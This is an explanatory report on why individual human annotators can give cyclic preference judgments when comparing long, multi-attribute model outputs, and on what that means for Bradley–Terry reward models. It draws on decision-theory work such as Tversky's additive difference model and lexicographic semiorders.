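# Intransitive judgments by individual annotators comparing long, multi-attribute model outputs

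## How people label pairs of responses, and what a cyclic judgment is

Developers of language models collect human judgments of model outputs to measure quality and to train the models further. In the most common method, pairwise labeling, a person (the annotator) sees a prompt with two responses and says which response is better. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This method works best when an annotator's judgments fit a ranking of the responses from worst to best. Sometimes no ranking fits them, and the judgments are then called intransitive.

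Suppose a prompt asks whether a town of 8,000 people should replace its gas boilers with a shared heat-pump network. One annotator judges three answers, each about two pages long. Answer A has accurate figures and reliable sources, but it is dense and hard to read. Answer B covers everything the town might ask about, from planning law to very cold winters, but several of its claims cite sources that don't fully support them. Answer C is clear and pleasant to read but lacks detail.

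Comparing A and B, the annotator checks a few of B's citations, loses trust in B and picks A. Comparing B and C, the annotator picks B because C has obvious gaps next to B's coverage. Comparing C and A, the annotator finds no errors in either, but picks C because it reads easily and some paragraphs of A take three attempts. The annotator has a decent reason for each choice, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no answer is best.

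The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in general, that they occur when "different attributes dominate different comparisons", but this explanation includes no measurement of how often people make cyclic judgments. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) shows that ratings that can be combined into cycles are easy to find. The researchers needed cyclic preferences for their experiments, so they used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated responses on honesty, helpfulness and two other criteria. They looked for sets of three responses whose ratings form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair, and they assembled four test sets of 216 to 363 instances. The researchers switched the criteria themselves, and no judge had given the resulting cyclic judgments.

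An *attribute* is a quality on which responses differ and people judge them, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. A *triad* is a set of three responses to the same prompt, where one judge has compared all three pairs. *Transitivity* means that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A *cycle*, or cyclic judgment, is a set of verdicts in which one judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

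If the judge may not declare a tie, a triad has eight possible outcomes, since each of the three pairs has two possible winners. Six of these match the six possible orderings of three responses, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. An annotator who flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triads, so a cycle rate near 25% means the judgments follow almost no ordering. When a judge has compared every pair, any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. If the third response in the longer cycle beats the first, those two and the second form a cycle of three. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a cycle that is one response shorter, and the same argument applies again.

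### The task as annotators meet it

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions given to 16 experts who compared long research reports by AI systems. Each expert held at least a master's degree and began with 20 practice pairs, for which the researchers had already agreed on the correct labels. Experts who matched fewer than 80% of those labels did not go on to the actual labeling.

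The annotator sees the query at the top of the page and two reports side by side below it, in random order and with nothing identifying the systems that produced them. The annotator first notes what the query asks for, then reads Report 1 and Report 2 in full, one after the other, without comparing them. On a second reading, the annotator compares the reports on four dimensions: alignment (whether the report answers the question that was asked), usefulness, completeness and coherence. The annotator must then choose one report, with no option for a tie, justify the choice in one to three sentences, and optionally rate their confidence. Lv and colleagues encourage their experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and they flag anything under three minutes.

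Lv and colleagues ask annotators for a holistic judgment, meaning one overall verdict across the four dimensions without scoring each one first. They deliberately set no weights, because they want the labels to capture how people trade the dimensions off from one query to the next. When the dimensions conflict, annotators use a priority order as a tie-breaker, with alignment first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. These instructions leave a good deal of room for what happened with the heat-pump answers, because an annotator can decide one pair on sourcing and another on coverage without breaking any of them. The priority order narrows that freedom somewhat, but it applies only once the annotator has decided that the dimensions conflict.

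At least three experts judge each pair, and the majority's choice becomes the label. The training data consist of the query, the preferred report and the rejected report. The written reasons are used only for auditing, so a reward model trained on these labels gets no information about which attribute decided each choice, which someone would need to know to understand a cycle.

Other projects vary the answer format. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset, uses a six-step scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other. It has no midpoint, but annotators can mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people judge each pair, and the researchers average the three scores that agree best. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave participants five options, with "about the same" in the middle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from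 Human Feedback* (2025) describes graded scales like these as the most common way to collect preferences. Unlike a forced choice, a graded scale records how strongly an annotator prefers one response, but it still yields one verdict per pair, and those verdicts can also form a cycle.

### From verdicts to scores

To get from verdicts to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), with sA and sB as the scores of the two responses:

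P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(sA − sB))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable.

No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A:

1. A above B means sA > sB, and B above C means sB > sC, so sA > sC.
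2. C above A means sC > sA, which contradicts line 1.

The same limitation applies to any method that gives each response one number and favors the higher number, whether or not it uses an exponential. A larger reward model or more labels won't remove it.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a higher score makes a response more likely to be chosen but does not guarantee it, so a person whose choices follow the scores exactly will still sometimes produce a cycle. If A leads B by one point, B leads C by one point, and the three verdicts are independent, about 13% of such triads will be cycles. If all three responses have the same score, the figure is 25%, the same as for an annotator who flips a coin. A single observed cycle may therefore be a slip by someone with a consistent ordering. The scores cannot represent a person who, over repeated comparisons, would pick A over B, B over C and C over A more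 often than not. Training on that person's labels still returns a set of scores, but never one that matches all three preferences.

### Cycles in one person and cycles in a crowd

Cycles can also appear when nobody has judged cyclically. Take three annotators, each with a settled ranking of the heat-pump answers:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (accurate) | B (complete) | C (clear) |
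| 2 | B (complete) | C (clear) | A (accurate) |
| 3 | C (clear) | A (accurate) | B (complete) |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each vote is two to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle although every annotator is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The three rankings don't have to be equally common. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) covers a population that holds these same rankings in any proportions, and the majority cycles whenever each group makes up less than half of the whole.

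A dataset of AI-generated graphic designs contains the crowd's cycles without the individual's. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had professional designers compare all six pairs among four images for each prompt. Five designers judged every prompt, on one of nine criteria such as typography or color harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. That comes to 14,400 triads from individual judges, and Zhu and colleagues found no cycle in any of them. The majority of the five designers nevertheless cycled on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. (Five random rankings would give a majority cycle on about 21%.)

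The count of zero is somewhat suspicious, because even careful people make mistakes on close calls, yet not one cycle appeared in 14,400 triads. Zhu and colleagues also write that designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", which may mean that the procedure removed contradictions as they arose. The image comparisons are good evidence that majority judgments can cycle when individuals are consistent, but much weaker evidence that individual judgments don't cycle. That evidence is weaker still for two-page answers, which nobody can take in at a glance.

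Writing on reward models often treats the two phenomena as one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a large collection of preference data, describes human preferences as often intransitive, but the cycles it describes are clusters of inconsistent labels across similar prompts and responses. It lists near ties and conflicts between groups of annotators among their sources. Resolving a conflict between groups requires deciding whose preferences should count or modeling each group separately. Neither would help with the annotator who compared the heat-pump answers, because that annotator disagrees with nobody else. From here on, this report covers cycles within one person's judgments.

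### Why cycles usually go unseen

To detect a cycle in one person's judgments, a researcher needs three responses to the same prompt, that person's judgments on all three pairs, and a record of who made each judgment. Few datasets of long responses include all of this.

Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. Wang and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt, from two different models, so their 40,476 samples contain no triads. Lv and colleagues generated several candidate reports per query but kept only the best two for experts to compare, because a model learns more from close comparisons between good reports than from easy ones. Their dataset has more than 5,000 queries and at least three experts per pair, but it also contains no triads. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. *How Many Human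 Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) counts it among open-ended evaluations, which suit broad coverage of prompts. Each vote covers one pair of answers, and the site is not designed to have the same visitor compare a third answer with both.

When a prompt has three responses, the project may give the three pairs to three different people. If the labels form a cycle, nobody can tell whether any one annotator would have produced a cycle alone or whether three consistent people disagreed. Dividing the work is otherwise sensible, and Lv and colleagues rotate annotators across queries so that no one person's taste has too much influence. Some public releases also omit the annotators' identities, as Zhu and colleagues point out about ImageReward, an earlier collection of image rankings.

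Other labels cannot form cycles because of how they are produced. Developers often ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs, which always agree with the ranking. The same is largely true of the largest collection of human preferences over long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026). It has 1.3 million pairwise judgments on about 300,000 questions, but nearly all of them derive from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still ended with the higher vote score. Preferences that follow a score can't form a cycle, whatever the individual voters thought.

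Jahan and colleagues test for cycles in language models acting as judges, not in people. The rates ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. They also point out that three answers are not always enough for a test. If B beats both A and C in the first two comparisons, the third cannot complete a cycle. It can do so only when the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A cycle rate therefore depends on which triads the researcher includes in the denominator. The coin-flipping annotator cycles on 25% of all triads, but on 50% of those where the first two verdicts form a chain.

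The time required discourages people from collecting triads on purpose. At 10 to 15 minutes a pair, one annotator needs 30 to 45 minutes for a single triad and 60 to 90 minutes for all six pairs among four reports. Lv and colleagues use the usual quality checks: they include pairs with known answers in every batch, measure agreement between annotators, and have a lead annotator audit a sample of the results. An annotator could pass all of these checks and still make cyclic judgments, because none of them compares one person's verdicts on related pairs.

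## Comparison rules that produce cycles

An annotator can compare two responses in two ways. The first is to form an overall opinion of each response separately and pick the one they rate higher. The second is to take one attribute at a time, note which response is ahead and by how much, and combine those differences into a verdict. In the influential psychology paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) pictures the options as rows of a table and the attributes as columns, so the first method means working along the rows and the second means working down the columns.

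An annotator who scores each response as a whole cannot produce a cycle, because scores put the responses in an order. This holds whether the scores come from adding up attributes or from a general impression, provided each response keeps the same score in every comparison and the annotator makes no slips. Cycles are possible when the annotator compares responses attribute by attribute. The annotator then judges only how much better one response is than another, and these judgments can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

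Tversky argued that people generally find it easier to compare options one attribute at a time than to evaluate each option as a whole. Judging which of two job candidates is more intelligent takes a single scale, but judging one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability together requires deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. Comparing by attribute also makes it easy to see when one option is slightly better on everything, and it lets a judge cancel out differences that roughly balance, such as one house's style against another's location. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Landry and Webb (2019) in *Pairwise Normalization* support this argument, since people in them typically compare two options on one attribute at a time.

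The layout of the task also affects how people compare options. Tversky expected people to score options whole when they see the options one after another, and to compare by attribute when the attributes come one after another, as in a political campaign that takes up one issue at a time. Lv and colleagues combine both formats by having experts read each whole report before comparing the reports by dimension. But long reports don't present their attributes separately. An expert has to judge a report's coherence from many pages of prose, and some experts may fall back on the overall impression from their first reading.

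### Ignoring small gaps on the most important attribute

Suppose an annotator cares most about accuracy, but knows that checking a few claims can't reliably separate an 8 from a 9. The annotator therefore takes the more accurate response if it is at least 2 points ahead, and otherwise takes the clearer one. Three responses have these ratings:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
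| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

A is only 1 point more accurate than B, so the annotator compares them on clarity and prefers B. B is only 1 point more accurate than C, so the annotator again compares on clarity and prefers C. But A is 2 points more accurate than C, so the annotator compares them on accuracy and prefers A. These three judgments form a cycle. The annotator applied the same rule correctly each time, so repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle.

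Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A semiorder is a ranking that ignores differences below a threshold. The threshold causes the cycle, because A can be about as accurate as B, and B about as accurate as C, while A is clearly more accurate than C. A strict priority order, in which any difference in accuracy settles the comparison, never cycles.

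The threshold is still sensible. In Tversky's example, an employer wants the more intelligent candidate but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so he treats candidates within 3 points of each other as equal and hires the more experienced one. Strict priority, without a threshold, would often be worse. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, point out that hardly anyone who puts price first when buying a house would give up a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars.

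Manzini and Mariotti state the rule for any number of attributes. The judge lists the attributes in order of importance and goes down the list until the two options differ by more than the threshold. The option ahead on that attribute wins, however far behind it is on later attributes. Each attribute can have its own threshold, because rescaling the ratings makes the thresholds equal.

One of their examples uses only three levels per attribute, and only the difference between the top and bottom levels counts. With new labels, it fits the heat-pump answers from the previous section:

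| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | poor | good |
| B | poor | middling | good |
| C | middling | good | poor |

The annotator looks at accuracy first, then clarity, then completeness. A beats B on accuracy. C and A are too close in accuracy for the gap to count, and C wins on clarity. Neither accuracy nor clarity separates B and C, and B wins on completeness. All three verdicts follow from one rule with a fixed order of priorities, although an observer might conclude that the annotator keeps changing criteria because a different attribute decides each pair.

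Real instructions can come close to this rule. For example, Lv and colleagues give their experts a tie-breaking order. An expert who skips a dimension whenever the two reports seem about equal on it is using a lexicographic semiorder, and it would be hard to follow the instruction any other way.

### Counting the attributes each response wins

An annotator who cares equally about accuracy, completeness and clarity might pick whichever response is better on two of the three.

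| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

B beats A because it is ahead on completeness and clarity, C beats B because it is ahead on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C because it is ahead on accuracy and completeness. This is the same cycle as under the threshold rule, although an annotator who added up the ratings would call all three responses equal.

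Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter*, point out that Condorcet's paradox can arise within one person, with attributes taking the place of voters. From best to worst, the outputs rank A, C, B on accuracy; B, A, C on completeness; and C, B, A on clarity. Each ranking is consistent, but majority rule produces a cycle because A ranks above C, C above B, and B above A on two of the three attributes each.

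Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, retell an example from Butler and Blavatskyy's work on choices under risk, in which a reward goes to whoever picks the portfolio that earns more over the year. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A earns more than B, and B more than C, each with probability 2/3. But C earns more than A with probability 5/9, because C wins whenever it pays $5 million (1/3) and also when it pays $2 million while A pays $1 million (2/9). All three portfolios pay $3 million on average, so the averages, like the equal totals in the table, give no reason to prefer one. Someone who is paid only for winning is right to count wins, but whether a cycle can be reasonable for long responses is a separate question.

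Counting ignores the size of each lead. If A's accuracy rose from 3 to 10, B would still beat A by two attributes to one, and the cycle would remain. Few annotators would disregard a lead of 9 points, so strict counting poorly describes how people treat very unequal responses. Counting is more plausible when the leads look similar and the annotator cannot easily say how much each is worth. In a 1954 experiment by May that Landry and Webb cite, 17 of 62 people choosing between hypothetical spouses cycled, all in the direction that counting predicts.

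The count also depends on how the guidelines divide quality into attributes. If they replaced accuracy with "correct facts" and "reliable sources", and the three responses ranked the same on both, A and B would each win two attributes, so neither would have a majority. Landry and Webb describe a similar effect in people who weigh attributes without counting them. Job applicants gave job security more weight when researchers split it into the applicant's own security and the stability of the firm.

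### Weighing the size of each lead

The *additive difference model*, also from Tversky's paper, covers judges who do take the size of each lead into account. The judge turns every gap into points, positive if A is ahead and negative if B is ahead, and adds them up. A beats B if

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) > 0

Here uᵢ(A) is how good the judge considers A on attribute i, and the difference function φᵢ converts a gap on that attribute into points. Larger gaps earn more points, and a lead for A counts as much as an equal lead for B, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ).

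If the points are proportional to the gap, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ with a fixed weight tᵢ, the model reduces to scoring. The sum is A's weighted total minus B's, and the response with the higher total wins, so adding up attribute ratings with fixed weights cannot produce a cycle. If the points are not proportional to the gap, the sum does not separate into one total for A and another for B.

In every comparison in the counting example, one response leads by 2 on one attribute and trails by 1 on the other two. For example, A leads B by 2 on accuracy and trails by 1 on completeness and clarity. If the judge uses the same function φ for all three attributes, A beats B when φ(2) is larger than 2φ(1), and the other two comparisons depend on the same inequality.

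| How the judge treats gaps | Points for a gap of 1 | Points for a gap of 2 | Points for A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 2 | 2 to 2 | three ties |
| Counts wins only | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |
| Takes square roots | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 to 2 | B beats A, C beats B, A beats C |
| Squares the gaps | 1 | 4 | 4 to 2 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
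| Neglects gaps of 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 to 0 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

A judge who finds no winner here must value a gap of 2 at exactly twice a gap of 1. Any other valuation produces a cycle, whose direction depends on whether the larger gap counts for more or less than twice the smaller one. Annotators could easily do either. They may count the larger gap for more when one weak citation seems a minor flaw but two destroy trust in the whole answer. They may count it for less when an answer is already hard to read and making it harder matters little.

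In the additive difference model, a judge who uses every rating in every comparison can still produce cycles. Tversky noted that most other explanations of cycles assume that people shift their attention between comparisons and discard some information. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case of the model, in which one difference function stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps. Butler and Pogrebna likewise describe the preference for the likelier winner as an extreme non-linear version of the model, in which a larger gap counts no more than a smaller one.

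Tversky proved when a judge of this kind is transitive:

- With one attribute, always.
- With two attributes, if and only if φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t, so that the two functions have the same shape apart from a change of unit.
- With three or more attributes, if and only if every difference function is linear.

The first table illustrates the reason for the two-attribute condition. A, B and C have accuracies of 9, 8 and 7 and clarities of 3, 5 and 7. A and B differ by 1 in accuracy and 2 in clarity, as do B and C, while A and C differ by twice as much on both attributes. Suppose a judge scores an accuracy gap by squaring it and a clarity gap by multiplying it by 0.75. B then beats A, with 1.5 points for clarity against 1 for accuracy, and C beats B by the same score. But A beats C, with 4 points for accuracy against 3 for clarity, which completes the cycle without any threshold.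 If the judge squared the clarity gaps too, doubling both gaps would quadruple the points for both attributes, so the attribute that decided the smaller comparisons would also decide the larger one.

Tversky's proof extends this from doubling to every other multiple. If a lead of *a* on accuracy exactly offsets a lead of *b* on clarity, transitivity requires 2*a* to offset 2*b*, *a*/2 to offset *b*/2, and so on, so the two functions must have the same shape. A third attribute makes the requirement stricter, because one large lead can be weighed against two smaller leads on different attributes. Functions of the same shape can then still produce a cycle, as with the square-root judge.

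Landry and Webb's own model has both properties. They start from evidence in neuroscience that the brain encodes values relative to one another, and they measure a lead of x over y as (x − y)/(x + y). Going from 1 to 2 then matters more than going from 2 to 3. With two attributes, the response whose ratings have the larger product wins, and since the product is a score, no cycle is possible. With three attributes, the ratings in the counting example do cycle. B's leads over A are worth 1/5 on completeness and 1/3 on clarity, 0.53 in total, while A's lead on accuracy is worth 2/4, or 0.50. B wins narrowly, and the other two pairs have the same margin. For responses that are each best, middle and worst on one attribute in this pattern, Landry and Webb prove that any cycle must follow the majority of attributes. (If the logarithm of each rating serves as uᵢ, theirs is an additive difference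 model with φ(δ) = tanh(δ/2), a curve that flattens as gaps grow.)

Under the theorem, a judge with even one curved function must produce a cycle for some possible combinations of ratings, but a given set of three responses may not have those ratings.

### Responses along a line

The additive difference model is hard to test because its functions can have so many shapes. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, simplify it for options spaced evenly along a line, where each step gives up a fixed amount of one attribute for a fixed amount of another. They apply it to five gambles from Tversky's experiments, which run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The responses with accuracies of 9, 8 and 7 lie on such a line too. If the judge's preference depends only on how many steps d separate two responses, Ranyard and colleagues' formula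 becomes:

preference for the clearer response = a₀ + a₁d

A positive value of a₀ + a₁d favors the clearer response, and a negative value favors the more accurate one. With a₀ = 1.5 and a₁ = −1, the value is +0.5 for neighbors and −0.5 for responses two steps apart, so B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Cycles arise when the line changes sign, at d = −a₀/a₁, within the range of distances between the options.

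Ranyard and colleagues allow for variable choices by turning this value into a probability with the logistic formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to differences in score. A value of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%, so this judge picks B over A, C over B and A over C 62% of the time each. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. However, if the three verdicts are independent, a single pass through the pairs yields a cycle about 29% of the time, barely more than the 25% for coin flips.

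Five equally spaced options on a line form ten triads. Three of these triads are cyclic if the direction of preference reverses between distances of one and two steps, five if it reverses between two and three, and three if it reverses between three and four. In every cyclic triad, the two shorter distances are below the reversal point and the longest is above it.

Ranyard and colleagues also replace the sloping line with a step, which gives a lexicographic semiorder when the two levels have opposite signs. The same triads produce cycles with either function. With the sloping line, choices become less certain as the distance approaches the point where the sign changes, while with the step they stay equally certain up to the threshold. Researchers can look for that difference in repeated choices, but they can't tell from a single set of verdicts whether an annotator weighed everything or ignored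 small gaps.

Tversky gives an everyday example of small steps adding up. A buyer starts with a basic car at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and more, because each price seems negligible next to the cost of the car. At $2,593, the buyer would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras. The same could happen when an annotator compares long answers that each contain one more section than the last. Each added section might seem worth a little more reading, but the annotator might still prefer the shortest answer to the longest.

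### Which triads are at risk

Under all of these rules, cycles depend on trade-offs between attributes. Suppose A is better than B and C on every attribute. Under a lexicographic semiorder, the first difference large enough to count favors A. For a judge who counts attributes, all of them favor A, and in the additive difference model every term of the sum is positive. A therefore wins both comparisons. In a cycle of three, each response wins once and loses once, so A can't belong to one. Neither can a response that is worse than the other two on every attribute, because it loses both comparisons.

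Three responses can form a cycle only if each is better than each of the others on at least one attribute. Suppose B is better than C on every attribute, while A has strengths and weaknesses against both. B beats C, so a cycle would require C to beat A and A to beat B. But B does better against A than C does on every attribute, so if C beats A, B must beat A too.

This argument fails when the judge ignores every gap between two responses. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) simulates choices with a lexicographic semiorder that picks at random if no gap exceeds the threshold. Suppose three responses are rated (9, 7), (8, 6) and (7, 5) on two attributes, and the judge notices only gaps of 2 or more. The first response is better than the second on both attributes, and the second is better than the third on both, but the judge chooses at random in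 each of these pairs. The judge reliably prefers the first response to the third, so a cycle occurs when both random choices go to the worse response, which happens one time in four.

Under a lexicographic semiorder with two attributes, three responses form a cycle exactly when they meet three conditions. Their order by clarity must be the reverse of their order by accuracy, each neighboring pair must differ in accuracy by less than the threshold, and the most and least accurate responses must differ by at least the threshold. The spread in accuracy therefore lies between one and two thresholds. If B's accuracy in the first table were 7 instead of 8, A would beat both of the others and there would be no cycle. Tversky spaced the options in his experiments with such thresholds in mind, and he thought researchers were unlikely to find consistent cycles without a model to guide their choice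 of options. Nobody spaces a language model's responses this way, so a judge with a threshold may compare many triads without producing a cycle.

An annotator who prefers whichever response wins on more of three attributes, with no ties on any of them, produces a cycle among three responses only if each response is best on one attribute, second on another and worst on the third. Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 have this pattern, so a cycle would occur about 6% of the time if the rankings were random and independent. The real figure is probably lower because attributes are often correlated. For example, a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more accurate and more complete.

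How evenly matched responses must be to produce a cycle depends on the judge. In the counting example, raising A's accuracy from 3 to 4 ends the cycle under Landry and Webb's rule, because A's lead over B in accuracy is then worth 0.60, against 0.53 for B's leads on the other attributes. A judge who only counts attributes would still cycle however accurate A became. Frequent cycles therefore require either judges who give little weight to the size of a gap or responses whose strengths nearly balance.

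Data collection can make balanced responses more common. Lv and colleagues kept the best two reports for each query. A project that kept the best three would discard many reports that are worse on every attribute, so a larger share of its triads would consist of reports with different strengths and similar overall quality.

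## When the other response changes the standard of comparison

An annotator who scores each response as a whole can still produce a cycle if a response's score changes from one comparison to the next. The score may change because the other response affects what the annotator notices and how good a feature looks.

An annotator's choices among three new answers to the question about gas boilers can form a cycle. Answer A cites a source for its estimate of the heat-pump network's cost. Answer B is the most complete, but its cost estimate is badly wrong and has no source. Answer C is short and very clear, and its estimate is right but also unsourced. Comparing A and B, the annotator follows A's source, discovers B's error and picks A. Comparing B and C, the annotator sees no source for either estimate, doesn't think to check them, and picks B for its coverage. Comparing C and A, the annotator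 confirms C's estimate with A's source and picks C because it is clearer.

The cycle arises because A's source lets the annotator see an error in B that stays hidden when B is compared with C, so B effectively gets a lower score against A than against C. Noticing a missing source only when the other answer has one would not be enough to cause a cycle. If the annotator normally deducts a point for a missing source but forgets to when neither answer has one, the result is the same, because both answers would have lost that point.

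The psychologists Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found cycles of this kind in judgments of similarity. When asked which of two objects was more like a target, people reliably chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In another of their experiments, the set of objects on display determined which features stood out. Similarity is a looser notion than quality, though, and people may feel less need to be consistent about it.

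### Gaps that count against only one side

Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, produced cycles by leaving information out. Each product had values for only two of three attributes, so any two products could be compared directly on just one. In the portable computer example, A had a longer battery life than B, B was faster than C, and C had more memory than A. Anyone who relied on the shared attribute would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

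Of the 94 people who chose between all three pairs of computers, 26 produced this cycle, as did 20 of 142 people choosing yogurts and 16 of 131 choosing cordless phones. Only two people across the three groups produced the opposite cycle. This imbalance is strong evidence that random slips don't explain the pattern, because under the Bradley–Terry model the two directions are equally likely whatever the scores.

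In a follow-up, 115 museum visitors explained their choices in writing, and many treated the same missing value differently depending on the pair. When an option was behind on the shared attribute, they held the missing value against it in 20% of cases and explicitly excused the missing value in 1%. When the option was ahead, they did so in 10% and 12% of cases, respectively. One visitor who didn't know the distance to a health club wrote that a long drive would make membership pointless, while another wrote that driving time was not usually a problem.

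An annotator could treat an unsourced figure the same way, worrying about it when the answer already seems weaker and letting it pass when the answer seems stronger. Annotators' confidence ratings might not reveal this. In another study by Kivetz and Simonson, people found it easier to choose the option that was ahead on the shared attribute than the one that was behind, with average difficulty ratings of 3.4 and 4.1 out of 10.

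The findings about products apply better to claims an annotator can't verify than to topics an answer leaves out, because a computer with no listed battery life still has a battery, while an answer that gives no timetable doesn't have one.

### Inferring the scale from the pair

An annotator new to a subject may not know whether 40 sources is a lot for a research report. The number seems high next to a report with 15 and low next to one with 90. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people in this position can reasonably treat the options in front of them as a sample of what is normal.

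Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie used this idea to predict cycles in *Transitivity in Context* (2015), an experimental study that McKenzie and colleagues summarize. They invented three attributes for sound systems, so that nobody could know beforehand what a good value was:

| Sound system | Harmonic range | Sound depth | Acoustic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 mill | 17 sones | 3.4 phons |
| B | 26 mill | 12 sones | 2.0 phons |
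| C | 16 mill | 29 sones | 1.4 phons |

Someone who sees only A and B can infer that A is relatively good on depth and power and B on range. If the three attributes matter about equally, A is the sensible choice. By the same reasoning, B beats C, and C beats A. A judge who counts attributes would make the same choices, but this judge makes them because nobody can tell whether a 5-sone gap is large or small.

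In this analysis, the judge has a consistent ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes when the sample changes. Seeing A and B suggests the order C, A, B from best to worst; seeing B and C suggests A, B, C; and seeing A and C suggests B, C, A. The judge must have largely forgotten the earlier pairs, since someone who remembered all three systems would have the same information each time.

Müller-Trede and colleagues had people make each choice repeatedly and tested the results against the *triangle inequality*, which says that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1. The inequality holds if every choice comes from a ranking, even if the ranking changes at random between choices, because any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. Someone who picks A over B 80% of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, gets 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, which is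 above the limit. With the sound systems, a third of participants violated the inequality by a statistically significant margin. In a second task, where some values were missing, more than half did so in the direction the theory predicted.

These rates are high, but the researchers chose the values to produce cycles, and counting attributes would explain the sound-system choices equally well. A better test would repeat the task with familiar attributes, which should reduce the effect of inference but not of counting. McKenzie and colleagues give no figure for such a test in their summary.

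Kivetz and Simonson found some evidence that inference isn't the whole explanation. They told everyone the typical range of each attribute and still found cycles. In another study, they showed people all three products before asking them to choose between two, so that everyone had the same information. A majority still chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. However, each person made only one choice per product category, and majority choices can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do.

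Annotators probably rely most on inferred scales at the start of a project and when judging qualities such as depth, which have no familiar unit. An annotator who has read a hundred research reports has a much better idea of normal sourcing, and one more report shouldn't change it much.

### Whether a cycle is always a mistake

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) explains the argument, then argues that it doesn't always apply. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with B. They pay a little to exchange B for A, a little more to exchange A for C, and again to exchange C for B. They have now paid three times and are back to having B.

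Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, replies that a rational person would refuse to go on trading once they saw what was happening. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, similarly argues that people can avoid harm by keeping what they have in doubtful cases. An annotator who is forced to choose can do neither, but the harm falls on the developer who uses the verdicts rather than on the annotator. A developer who follows the annotator's preferences and replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A records three improvements and ends up with A again. If the developer picks a winner by elimination, the result depends on the order of comparisons. B wins if A and C are compared first, and C wins if A and B are compared first.

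This makes cyclic verdicts awkward to use, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. A more direct objection is that a response's quality doesn't depend on what it is compared with. The philosopher John Broome, whose view Baumann discusses, holds that "better than" compares how much goodness two things have, as "taller than" compares their heights. If so, "better than" cannot form a cycle, and at least one verdict in any cycle is false.

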